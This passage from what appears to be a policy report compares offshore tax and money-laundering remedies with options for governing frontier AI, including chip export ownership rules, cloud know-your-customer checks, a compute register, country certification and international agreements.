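In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies. After about six weeks, on 10 November 2025, the bureau suspended the rule for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the United States and China.

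Suppose a Malaysian company with a listed Shenzhen company somewhere in its ownership chain wants to buy servers. Under the suspended rule, the result would depend on exactly how that chain is structured.

| Who owns the Malaysian buyer | Does the rule cover the buyer? |
|---|---|
| A Hong Kong firm owns 50%, and the listed company owns 60% of that firm | Yes |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 20% | Yes, because their shares add up to 50% |
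| A Hong Kong firm owns 100%, and the listed company owns 49% of that firm | No |
| The listed company's founder owns 100% personally | No, unless the founder is also on the list |
| A nominee holds 100% under a private agreement with the listed company | The papers would not show it |

The rule misses the buyer in the third row, where the listed company's economic share is 49%, yet it covers the buyer in the first row, where that share is only 30% (60% of 50%). The test works down the chain one company at a time, as the Treasury's test for financial sanctions does. In the first row, the Hong Kong firm counts as listed because a listed company owns more than half of it, so the Malaysian buyer counts too. In the third row, the first stake in the chain is too small for the rule to apply.

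A listed company can therefore escape by selling a few shares to a friendly investor. The rule made this riskier by warning exporters to look harder at buyers with a large listed minority owner, and by requiring a licence when an exporter knew of a listed owner but could not work out its percentage. But the rule has no separate test for control, so a buyer could still pass if a listed company held 49% of its shares and chose its directors. This gap is smaller for the most advanced chips, because exporters already need a licence to supply any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

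The suspensions have probably weakened the rule permanently. By January 2027, listed companies will have had 14 months since the first suspension to cut their stakes to 49%. Exporters have had little reason to pay for ownership research they may never need.

### Anthropic's ownership limit

AI companies can apply their own ownership tests. Anthropic had long refused to serve customers in certain countries, including China, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still sign up. In September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to exclude companies controlled by owners in those countries, wherever the companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

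Anthropic's test is wider than the government's in one respect, because it applies to any owner headquartered in an unsupported country, even one that isn't on a list. It also covers control, so a Chinese company with 49% of the shares and the power to choose the directors could fall under it. But Anthropic cannot demand documents from a foreign registry or prosecute a customer who lies, and a company it turns away can go to a competitor with looser terms or run an open-weight model. Such a private limit keeps a developer's own model from some customers, at least those who are honest about their owners, but does little to restrict access to AI in general.

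### Making advisers answer for their clients

In 2017, Britain made it a crime for a firm to fail to prevent its employees or agents from knowingly helping someone evade tax. Once prosecutors prove the evasion and the help, the firm is guilty unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent such help. If a Swiss banker with a London employer knowingly helped a client hide income, for example, the employer could face an unlimited fine even if its directors knew nothing. Under the older law, prosecutors usually had to prove that senior managers were involved, which gave managers a reason not to find out what their staff were doing.

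HMRC brought its first charge under the law only in August 2025, against an accountancy firm in the north of England. Eight years without a prosecution could mean that firms improved their procedures, since many wrote new policies and trained their staff, or that the threat of prosecution was empty. Nobody has distinguished between these explanations, and the number of charges cannot be used to do so.

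The offence would be little use against most jurisdictional arbitrage, because it requires an underlying crime. The EU's disclosure rules for tax schemes, known as DAC6, also cover lawful arrangements. An adviser who designs or helps to carry out a cross-border arrangement with certain warning signs must report it within 30 days, and member states share the reports. Some warning signs trigger this duty only if a tax advantage is one of the arrangement's main benefits. The rules don't ban any arrangements, but governments learn early what advisers are selling, so legislators can close a gap before thousands of clients use it. There is little solid evidence on how much tax this has saved. Cautious advisers also have a reason to report harmless arrangements, which tax authorities must then separate from the important ones.

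A similar duty could work for AI rules. An adviser who split a training project across three countries mainly to keep each part under a reporting threshold would have to describe the arrangement to a regulator. The regulator could not punish anyone for the arrangement, but would learn that the threshold was failing.

Legal privilege limits such duties. DAC6 lets member states excuse lawyers from reporting what privilege covers, and the duty then passes to another adviser or to the client. Originally the lawyer had to notify the other advisers, but in December 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this violated the confidentiality of legal advice, since even the notice reveals that the client consulted the lawyer. Passing the duty to the client seems a reasonable compromise, because the client already knows the facts and the lawyer can go on giving frank advice.

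American lawyers have successfully opposed comparable duties. After a leak of offshore files in 2021, members of Congress from both parties proposed the ENABLERS Act, which would have required company agents, trust companies, accountants and some lawyers to check their clients much as banks do. The House of Representatives passed a version in a defence bill in July 2022. The American Bar Association objected that it would endanger client confidentiality, and the measure failed in negotiations with the Senate that December. The United States has neither an ownership register for its own companies nor a general duty on the agents who set them up, although Findley and colleagues found in their experiment that those agents were among the least careful in the world.

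### Customer checks by cloud companies

Cloud companies are better placed than most offshore professionals to know what their customers are doing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks on anyone who uses enough computing power to train a frontier model.

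The threshold would be a number of operations, initially the number used to train a model such as GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how many operations a customer has used without looking at its code or data. A customer above the threshold would have to name its directors and beneficial owners, with dates of birth, nationalities and identity numbers, and explain in general terms what it was doing. The provider would verify this information, and warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold would give it time to do so. It would also keep records, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report customers who fitted a "high-risk" profile, for instance because their money came from an unclear source or because large amounts of data were moving to a country of concern.

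In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud providers can secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. They compare this role to airlines checking passengers and banks checking depositors. They think providers can probably use billing and technical data to tell a large training run from ordinary use of a finished model. But providers cannot confirm which data a customer trained on, or whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities, without access to the customer's code and data.

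In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. The identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and the training reports on one President Biden signed in 2023. The department had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The November 2026 chip rule now gives cloud companies a strong reason to check whether customers have Chinese parent companies, but this is much narrower than checking who is training a frontier model and why.

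### Evasion, cost and privacy

When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers began splitting their money into smaller deposits to avoid the reports. A developer could try the same with computing power. Instead of renting all 32,000 H200s for a training run of 10^26 operations from one company, it could rent 3,200 from each of ten. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, each company would see only a tenth of that, and none would be alerted.

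Splitting is harder with chips than with cash, because a frontier training run works best on one large, closely connected cluster. Egan and Heim also suggest that providers compare customer records. Competition law may restrict this, but cryptographic methods could let two companies check whether they share a customer without revealing their full lists.

Shell companies are a bigger weakness, and the problem has worsened since 2023. Egan and Heim expected the new American ownership reports to make it harder for customers to hide behind shell companies. Domestic companies are now exempt from reporting, so a cloud provider has no such official record to check a Delaware company's answers against.

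The cost of the scheme depends on how many customers it covers. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, which is a good reason not to copy the banking rules wholesale. But banks have hundreds of millions of accounts, whereas few customers spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. Providers already negotiate with those customers in person, and checking them thoroughly would cost very little compared with the contract.

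Privacy objections are also weaker for training than for everyday use. A developer that rents 30,000 chips is a large company, and its provider has to know how much it uses to bill it. When people run a finished model, Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, providers would face huge numbers of small requests, many from automated programs, and monitoring individual requests reveals far more about people. Customer checks on ordinary users would therefore cost more and intrude more, and they would still miss anyone who ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Ansari also argues that developers increasingly gain capability by using more computing power when a model runs, which a training threshold misses.

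Customers who value secrecy could move to providers in countries without such checks. Heim and colleagues say that the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. This is a serious problem for a small country acting alone, but less so for the United States, because a duty on American cloud companies could also cover their data centres abroad, and non-American operators in third countries have little AI compute. A frontier developer would struggle to rent enough chips from those operators, though a customer that needed only a few hundred could easily do so.

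Providers also have mixed motives, as server makers and company agents do. Some cloud companies own large stakes in the developers they serve, and others train frontier models in their own data centres, where there is no outside customer to check. Egan and Heim suggest that the duties could cover a company's own use too. Such duties also depend on enforcement. Few American banks complied with their reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

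### Paying insiders to report

Rewards for whistleblowers could help regulators who cannot see inside a cloud company. The strongest example comes from offshore banking, where Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker at UBS in Switzerland, told US authorities how the bank helped Americans evade tax. Years of ordinary requests to Switzerland had not exposed this. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 and later handed over details of thousands of accounts. Birkenfeld went to prison for his own part in the scheme, but in 2012 the US tax authority paid him $104 million.

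Egan and Heim suggest rewards for employees who report violations of customer checks, and in April 2025 two US senators proposed sharing fines for illegal chip exports with the people who report them. The Super Micro case suggests rewards could work, since warehouse workers, auditors and compliance staff may see things that officials do not. Rewards would work less well for lawful arbitrage, because without a violation there is no fine to share. Large rewards can also attract weak or malicious tips, which officials need staff to sort.

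### A register of large compute owners and users

Governments could combine these ideas in a register of large compute, which would be much smaller than a company register. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and only a minority of them were equipped for AI. Britain's overseas register, by comparison, covers about 31,000 companies. The number of AI sites has grown quickly since 2023, but a single agency could still keep track of them.

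| Entry | What it would record | Who could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Legal name, ultimate parent and beneficial owners | Company registries and lenders |
| Chips | Model, number and location | The seller's delivery records, location checks and inspections |
| Operator | Who runs the site and controls access | The landlord and the power company |
| Large user | Legal name, ultimate parent, beneficial owners and anyone it sublets to | The cloud company and the bank that handles payment |
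| Use | Total operations, and whether for training or for running models | Billing records |
| Changes | Sales, transfers and new large customers, within days | The other party to each deal |

The last column is the main improvement on existing ownership registers. Britain's register relies heavily on what companies choose to say about themselves, and the Super Micro auditors similarly relied on the buyer. With chips, two parties can report the same fact independently. Suppose Nvidia's customers report delivering 2,000 H200s to a data centre in Johor, and the data centre can account for only 1,200 in use. An official would then know to ask whether someone has smuggled the other 800 to China or left them in a warehouse.

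Companies should also have to register before they can get something they need, as foreign companies must in Britain before they can take legal title to land. A seller could refuse to deliver chips, and a cloud company could refuse to start a large contract, until the customer had a registration number. Some foreign companies seem to have met the British requirement by filing false entries, so regulators would also need the power and the staff to reject entries. For instance, they should reject an entry that names only a trustee.

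Full public access would be unwise because the exact location of valuable chips could help thieves and saboteurs, and a record of each customer's use would reveal its plans to competitors. A workable register might make public the names of large owners and operators, with their total capacity in broad bands, and give only regulators access to customer information and precise locations. Journalists could still compare the public entries with what they find at a site, which is probably how outsiders would catch many of the false ones.

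## Coordination between governments

When the French builder hid €5 million at a Swiss bank, France could not order the bank to report the account, and Swiss law made it a crime for bankers to reveal it. Swiss banks now send such information to France every year. Through both pressure and cooperation, governments have had more success against bank secrecy than against most other parts of the offshore system.

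### How bank secrecy ended

Tax authorities once had to ask for foreign bank data, and could do so only if they already suspected a particular taxpayer. In 2008–09 the G20, a group of large economies, made each tax haven sign at least 12 agreements to answer such requests. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as limited. Authorities still had no grounds to ask about accounts they didn't know existed, and many pairs of countries still had no agreement.

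The United States applied more pressure. UBS, the bank that Birkenfeld exposed, disclosed about 300 customers' names as part of its settlement with American prosecutors, according to The Week's *Switzerland*. To settle the wider dispute, the Swiss government promised to process a new American request for customer data within a year, and Washington gave up unilateral measures to obtain it (Swiss Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland on the request*). Dawn reported that by 2018 American authorities had pursued more than 80 institutions and Swiss banks had paid over $6 billion in fines.

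In 2010 Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign financial institutions to report their American customers. An institution that refuses loses 30% of certain payments from the United States. Almost all institutions agreed to report. Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents, and in 2013 the G20 endorsed automatic exchange of this information as a global standard. The OECD then wrote the rules, called the Common Reporting Standard.

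Under the standard, the Swiss bank has to find out where its customer is resident for tax. The builder's account belongs to a British Virgin Islands company that only holds investments, so the bank must also identify the people who control the company. Each year the bank sends their names, the balance, and the interest, dividends and sale proceeds to the Swiss tax authority, which forwards the report to France. French officials match the report to the builder by tax number, name, birth date or address and compare it with the builder's tax return.

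By December 2025, 116 jurisdictions had begun these exchanges. In 2024 they shared information on 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025).

### How much evasion fell

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where Boas and colleagues studied every report that foreign banks sent to the tax authority, about 650,000 a year, and matched them to Danes' tax returns, wealth and international transfers. To measure how much hidden money returned to Denmark, they compared transfers from people's own foreign accounts with payments from third parties, which people had no reason to change under the new rules. Large sums returned from tax havens, mostly to the richest 0.1% of households. Recorded wealth in Denmark rose by about one krone for every krone that arrived, which shows that the money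 had been hidden before.

Of every 100 kroner that would otherwise have stayed hidden, owners brought about 40 back to Denmark and began to declare another 20. About 10 more are still undeclared, but a random audit experiment showed that officials can find them by checking people whose returns don't match the bank reports. Boas and colleagues count all 70 as a fall in the offshore tax gap, although the last 10 bring in no tax until officials do the audits.

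The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that offshore evasion worldwide has fallen by a factor of about three, but this estimate relies heavily on the Danish results. Applying them to other countries is reasonable up to a point, because the same banks send the same kind of report to more than 100 other tax authorities, and later studies in France, South Africa and Colombia also found large improvements. However, the Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that developing countries with less capacity to process the reports may benefit less.

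### What the exchange misses

Boas and colleagues also looked at Danes who had moved money to or from their own accounts abroad. In close to 30% of these cases, the foreign bank had sent Denmark no report.

People can still hide wealth in companies. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) reports that companies and similar entities hold only 3% of reported accounts in a sample of 16 countries, but 48% of the wealth. About half of that wealth belongs to "active" companies, which do real business, and banks do not have to identify the owners of such companies. The builder could tell the bank that the British Virgin Islands company is a working consultancy. Bank staff are supposed to check this against the company's income and assets, but a thorough check takes work and may lose the bank a customer.

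Banks can also pass on the duty to report. *When Bankers Become Informants* (Bomare and Collin, 2025) studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man. For 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, the rules made smaller entities responsible for reporting instead of the bank. Some such entities belong to the clients they are supposed to report on. The bank reported only half of the remaining 19%, or less than a tenth of the total, and nobody knows how much of the 81% the smaller entities disclosed.

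The standard does not cover property, so some owners of offshore money bought property instead. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or roughly $45 billion, went into British real estate, according to Parrinello. In December 2025, 26 jurisdictions agreed to exchange property information (Accounting Times, *OECD welcomes international agreement to boost offshore real estate transparency*, 2025). About three times as many have committed to exchange information on crypto-assets, which is due to begin in 2027. Owners can also buy citizenship, for as little as $100,000, so that a bank reports them to the wrong country.

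The United States is the largest country that has not joined the Common Reporting Standard for exchanging bank data. It receives data on Americans under its own law but gives other countries less than it gets. A French resident who puts money in a Miami account through a Delaware company can therefore still go unnoticed by the French tax authorities. Some poor countries are left out because they cannot yet send bank data securely, which a country must be able to do before it can receive any.

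Havens' laws are better than their enforcement. By the end of 2025, official reviewers had approved the legal frameworks of 97% of the jurisdictions they had assessed, but judged only 63% to be on track in practice. Parrinello cites research which found that money returned from havens that enforced the standard strongly, but found no response in havens with weak enforcement.

### The grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can make banks wary of doing business in a country, though it cannot fine the country. It checks each country's laws against 40 recommendations on money laundering and terrorist financing, and judges how well they work by 11 outcomes. A country that does not correct serious weaknesses in time goes on the grey list, with a plan of reforms to complete. The FATF calls on governments to take measures against countries on a separate black list, which has long included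 Iran and North Korea.

Suppose a bank in New York earns $200,000 a year handling dollar payments for a bank in a newly listed country. The New York bank's regulators learn from the listing that the country is risky, so the bank spends another $300,000 on checks to protect itself from a fine. It would then do better to close the account. If enough banks do this, companies in the listed country struggle to pay foreign suppliers and press their own government to reform.

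Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF lists a country. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so the listing itself may account for only part of the fall. But governments behave as though they fear listing. The United Arab Emirates, for example, tightened its enforcement after it was listed in March 2022 and came off the list in February 2024.

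The reforms may have changed less than they appear to. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But in the experiment with company agents, the FATF's grades hardly predicted whether agents asked for identification. Heathershaw and Soares de Oliveira describe how Dubai was attracting sensitive business from London and Switzerland in the same years. The FATF has been more lenient with the United States, which received the lowest grade for company ownership in 2016 but did not go on the grey list.

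### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 140 countries and territories endorsed a minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group's profits in a tax haven are taxed at less than 15%, the haven can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

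The software firm that shifted $350 million to a haven with a 5% rate would owe another 10%, or $35 million, halving its yearly saving to $35 million. Companies may exclude a modest return on the staff and equipment they have in the haven, but this firm has none there. A low rate no longer helps the company much, so the haven may as well collect the tax itself. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups in 2025.

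Governments first expected the minimum tax to increase corporate tax revenue worldwide by nearly 10%. The EU Tax Observatory calculated in its 2024 report that a growing list of loopholes had halved the expected gain. The United States then obtained a much larger exception. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. That June the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed to exempt multinationals with an American parent company, and Congress dropped the plan. In January 2026 the wider group of countries adopted the exemption, called the "side-by-side" arrangement, on the grounds that the United States already has its own minimum tax on foreign profits.

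American groups still have to pay a haven's own top-up tax, so their profits in Bermuda do not become tax-free. But if a haven does not charge that tax, other countries can no longer collect the difference. The American tax on foreign profits is a weaker backstop because it lets a company average its foreign profits across countries, so high taxes on a factory in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. American companies also shifted a larger share of their foreign profits than others did in 2023, so the exemption covers the companies for which the minimum tax mattered most.

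### What made these measures work

Bank-information exchange has the best-documented results of the three. The United States was willing to threaten foreign banks with prosecution and the loss of American income, so the banks had much more to lose than their secretive customers could pay them. The banks also already recorded the account balances that governments wanted to know, and a bank either reports a balance or doesn't. It is harder to measure a multinational's profit in one country, and harder still to judge whether a country's defences against money laundering are good.

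Countries are harder to influence if they have few intermediaries worth penalising or if no powerful state is pressing them. But a state strong enough to apply that pressure can also exempt itself, and the United States has stayed largely outside both the banking standard and the minimum tax.

Many developing countries want tax rules that depend less on a few rich states. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a UN convention, still under negotiation, that would give them more say over how to tax multinationals and wealthy individuals. The convention comes with separate agreements on cross-border services and tax disputes. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, so the convention may have broader support but less force than the earlier measures.

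### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose similar pressure on countries with weak AI rules. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies, after checking that they had adopted minimum safety standards and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. The scheme would not cover military AI.

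Aviation is the closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short. Trager and colleagues note that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft also became much safer, so these figures cannot show how much the audits contributed.

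Trager and colleagues give an example of a standard under which governments would license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and account for every chip they bought. The two thresholds are consistent, since 1,000 chips each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second would take 29 days to reach 10^24. However, they quickly became outdated. Assuming the same chip speed, training DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and California's threshold is 100 times higher than the one in the example. Trager and colleagues expected that the organisation setting the standard would have to keep adjusting the figure.

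Trager and colleagues' most original idea is to certify a country only if it writes limits on trade with uncertified countries into its own law. Countries that promise to punish a cheat usually each hope that another will bear the cost. Under this scheme, punishment would be automatic, and a government that wanted to spare an uncertified country would have to change its law and risk its own certificate. They concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left.

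Small countries that could not afford a regulator could ask the organisation to inspect companies for them. Countries with frontier developers would do their own inspections, which would keep foreign officials away from trade secrets. The most advanced countries might also get reserved seats on the governing board, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. In a shorter piece, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major jurisdictions could start the scheme and use their trade rules to get others to join.

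The limit on chip exports would probably work, because officials can count chips and few companies make them. The import ban is much less practical. If a furniture maker in Vietnam designs a chair with a model from an uncertified country, a customs officer in Rotterdam cannot tell from the chair which model the designer used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban limited to AI services that developers sell under their own names would be easier to enforce, though it would miss open-weight models.

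The United States would be the hardest country to certify or refuse. It has most of the world's AI compute, but it might not meet the standard if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them. Other countries would then have to either ban American AI and do without the best models, or certify the United States even though it fell short. They never faced this choice with tax havens such as Bermuda, which they could manage without.

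### Choosing what to coordinate

Governments do not need to agree on everything at once. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a framework for choosing, developed with the Institute for Law and AI and other research groups. It weighs four reasons to act internationally:

- Harm may cross borders, as when someone in one country uses a model to attack a hospital in another.
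- Companies may move to escape a national rule.
- Some governments may lack the staff or expertise to regulate alone.
- Companies and regulators may need compatible systems, for instance so that one country can use another's test results.

Dennis and colleagues apply these reasons to nine policy areas and find strong benefits from coordination in five: oversight of compute providers, content provenance (records of where an image or text came from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They find lower or mixed benefits for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation.

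The result for chip distribution is surprising because chips give governments some of their strongest leverage. One possible explanation is that the United States and a few partners can already control chips without a worldwide agreement. The framework covers where cooperation would be most useful, but a useful agreement can still be hard to enforce. The table combines the framework's priorities with the certification proposals and applies the lessons from tax.

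| Proposal | Who could apply pressure | What officials could count | Whom they could penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip limits on uncertified countries | The United States and its chipmaking partners | Chips sold and installed | Chip designers, server makers |
| Import ban on goods made with uncertified AI | Any large market | Very little | Importers, who may not know |
| Oversight of compute providers | The United States, home of the largest ones | Chip-hours and large customers | Cloud companies |
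| Model evaluations | Large markets | Test results, but not dangers the tests miss | Developers with sales there |
| Incident monitoring | Large markets | Only incidents that someone reports or discovers | Developers with sales there |
| Content provenance | Large markets | Missing or false labels | Large platforms, but few anonymous users |

Oversight of compute providers is the closest equivalent to the exchange of bank information between governments. A cloud company in Malaysia could report a large customer's chip-hours to the Malaysian government, which would pass the report to the government of the country where the customer's ultimate parent company is based. Such reports would expose a developer that trained a model abroad to avoid a duty at home, but they would be less effective if the developer's home government did not object to the training.

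### The moves of companies and regulators

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, describe the contest between regulators and companies as a game. A government first decides whether to regulate conduct within its borders. A company then decides whether to comply, leave the market or evade the rule through jurisdictional arbitrage. If it evades the rule, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to conduct abroad.

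Google Books is cited as an example of successful evasion. Google scanned the books in the United States, where the courts accepted its fair use defence, and showed extracts to readers in Europe. European copyright law did not apply to the scanning because it happened outside the EU. In Microsoft's dispute with the FBI, a court ruled that the company did not have to hand over emails stored in European data centres. Congress closed that gap in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to produce data wherever they keep it.

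Within one country, the game can end with no regulation, compliance, a mix of compliance and evasion, or withdrawal from the market. When countries compete, a company can share its gains with a permissive host through jobs and exports, which encourages the host to loosen its rules further. Lancieri and colleagues say Ireland did this for technology companies while other EU countries bore the costs. The international result depends on how far governments disagree and how much companies gain from selling one product everywhere.

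| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting the product is cheap, and governments tolerate some arbitrage | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Different rules are costly, and governments can bridge their disagreements | Cooperation on merger control |
| One power's rules for all | A large market sets a strict rule, and other governments do not insist on a different one | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers |
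| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented AI regulation with occasional bursts of cooperation, mainly within blocs of friendly countries. They think governments care too much about leading in AI to let another power write the rules. Events since then fit this forecast fairly well, but almost any mixture of conflict and agreement would. The model does not quantify what each side gains or loses, so it is more useful for explaining a government's choice than for predicting one.

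They assumed that the chip shortage would ease and data would become the main obstacle for developers, but chip production was still a binding constraint in 2026. Governments that control chips therefore have more power over a company that evades their rules than the model implies.

Lancieri and colleagues also observe that evasion is fairly rare, because companies know that governments can respond. The bigger danger may be that large countries weaken their own rules. On the website ProMarket, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold interpret President Trump's January 2025 order on AI as a possible invitation to companies to move to the United States for lighter regulation. In tax, it is usually small states that attract companies this way. If the United States did the same in AI, developers would have little reason to look for a haven, and the government best able to pressure havens would have little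 interest in doing so.

### What governments have agreed on AI

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU were among the first to sign, and the treaty takes effect after five ratifications. It requires governments to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies directly to public authorities but gives each country wide choice in how it deals with private companies, and a country that does little about a frontier developer faces no trade penalty.

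In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess AI's risks and opportunities, and a Global Dialogue for governments to discuss them. The panel can give countries a shared account of the evidence, which might narrow the disagreements that Lancieri and colleagues describe, but neither body can inspect a data centre or impose a rule.

A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where China and the United States both signed a declaration on AI risks. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025. New Delhi hosted the next summit a year later. Promises made at the summits are voluntary, but they can lead to legislation. California now requires the kind of safety framework that companies promised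 in Seoul.

Pax Silica comes closer to the kind of pressure that worked in tax. The United States launched this alliance in December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. Together the members could do a great deal to keep chips from a country with weak safety rules, but they formed the alliance to secure their supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data centres and to reduce dependence on rivals. Membership does not guarantee favourable treatment either, since Washington tightened chip licensing for five countries, including Singapore, in November 2026.

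China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a danger they share, but it places no duty on companies. An agreement on training frontier AI models would be harder to verify, since each side would have to trust the other's account of what was running in its data centres.

### The case against common rules

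Rivalry makes governments suspicious of inspections and of limits that might bind them more tightly than their competitors. Even allies disagree about what AI rules are for. Paech points out that after 2008 financial regulators could at least agree on the goal of stability, while governments regulating digital technology have conflicts over privacy, competition, free expression and innovation. Technical talks cannot settle these conflicts.

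Large companies may also capture an international agreement. A company that lobbies 30 governments separately may fail with some of them, but if it secures a weak common standard, it faces weak rules in all 30. This is why Lancieri and colleagues worry about harmonisation on the industry's terms. Common rules can also favour large developers if the paperwork costs a start-up as much as it costs Google.

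*Should artificial intelligence governance be centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds advantages in a central institution, including efficiency and political power. But such an institution can be slow and brittle, and strict rules may discourage countries from joining. The FATF and the banking standard encouraged countries to participate by putting those that stayed out at a disadvantage. An AI body without the power to do this would probably have to choose between strict rules for a few countries and loose ones for many.

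Mistakes in a treaty can also take a long time to correct. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, published by the Institute for Law and AI, gives an example from the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so it did not count as being in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a ban that covered it until 1979, twelve years after the treaty, and AI developers can change their methods much faster than that.

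When governments regulate AI differently, they can learn from one another's mistakes. If California's reporting requirements reveal dangers that the EU's rules miss, the EU can copy those requirements, whereas a single worldwide rule would leave nothing to compare. This is a good argument for variety in rules on hiring or chatbots, where a mistake mostly affects the country that made it. The argument is weaker for models that could cause a disaster abroad, because other countries would suffer from a failed experiment they had no say in.

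Paech proposes that governments cooperate where their interests align, accept differences elsewhere, and set conditions on access to their markets so that they keep some leverage over foreign companies. For frontier AI, governments could agree on a common form for reporting large training runs and serious incidents, even if they disagree about which models to allow.
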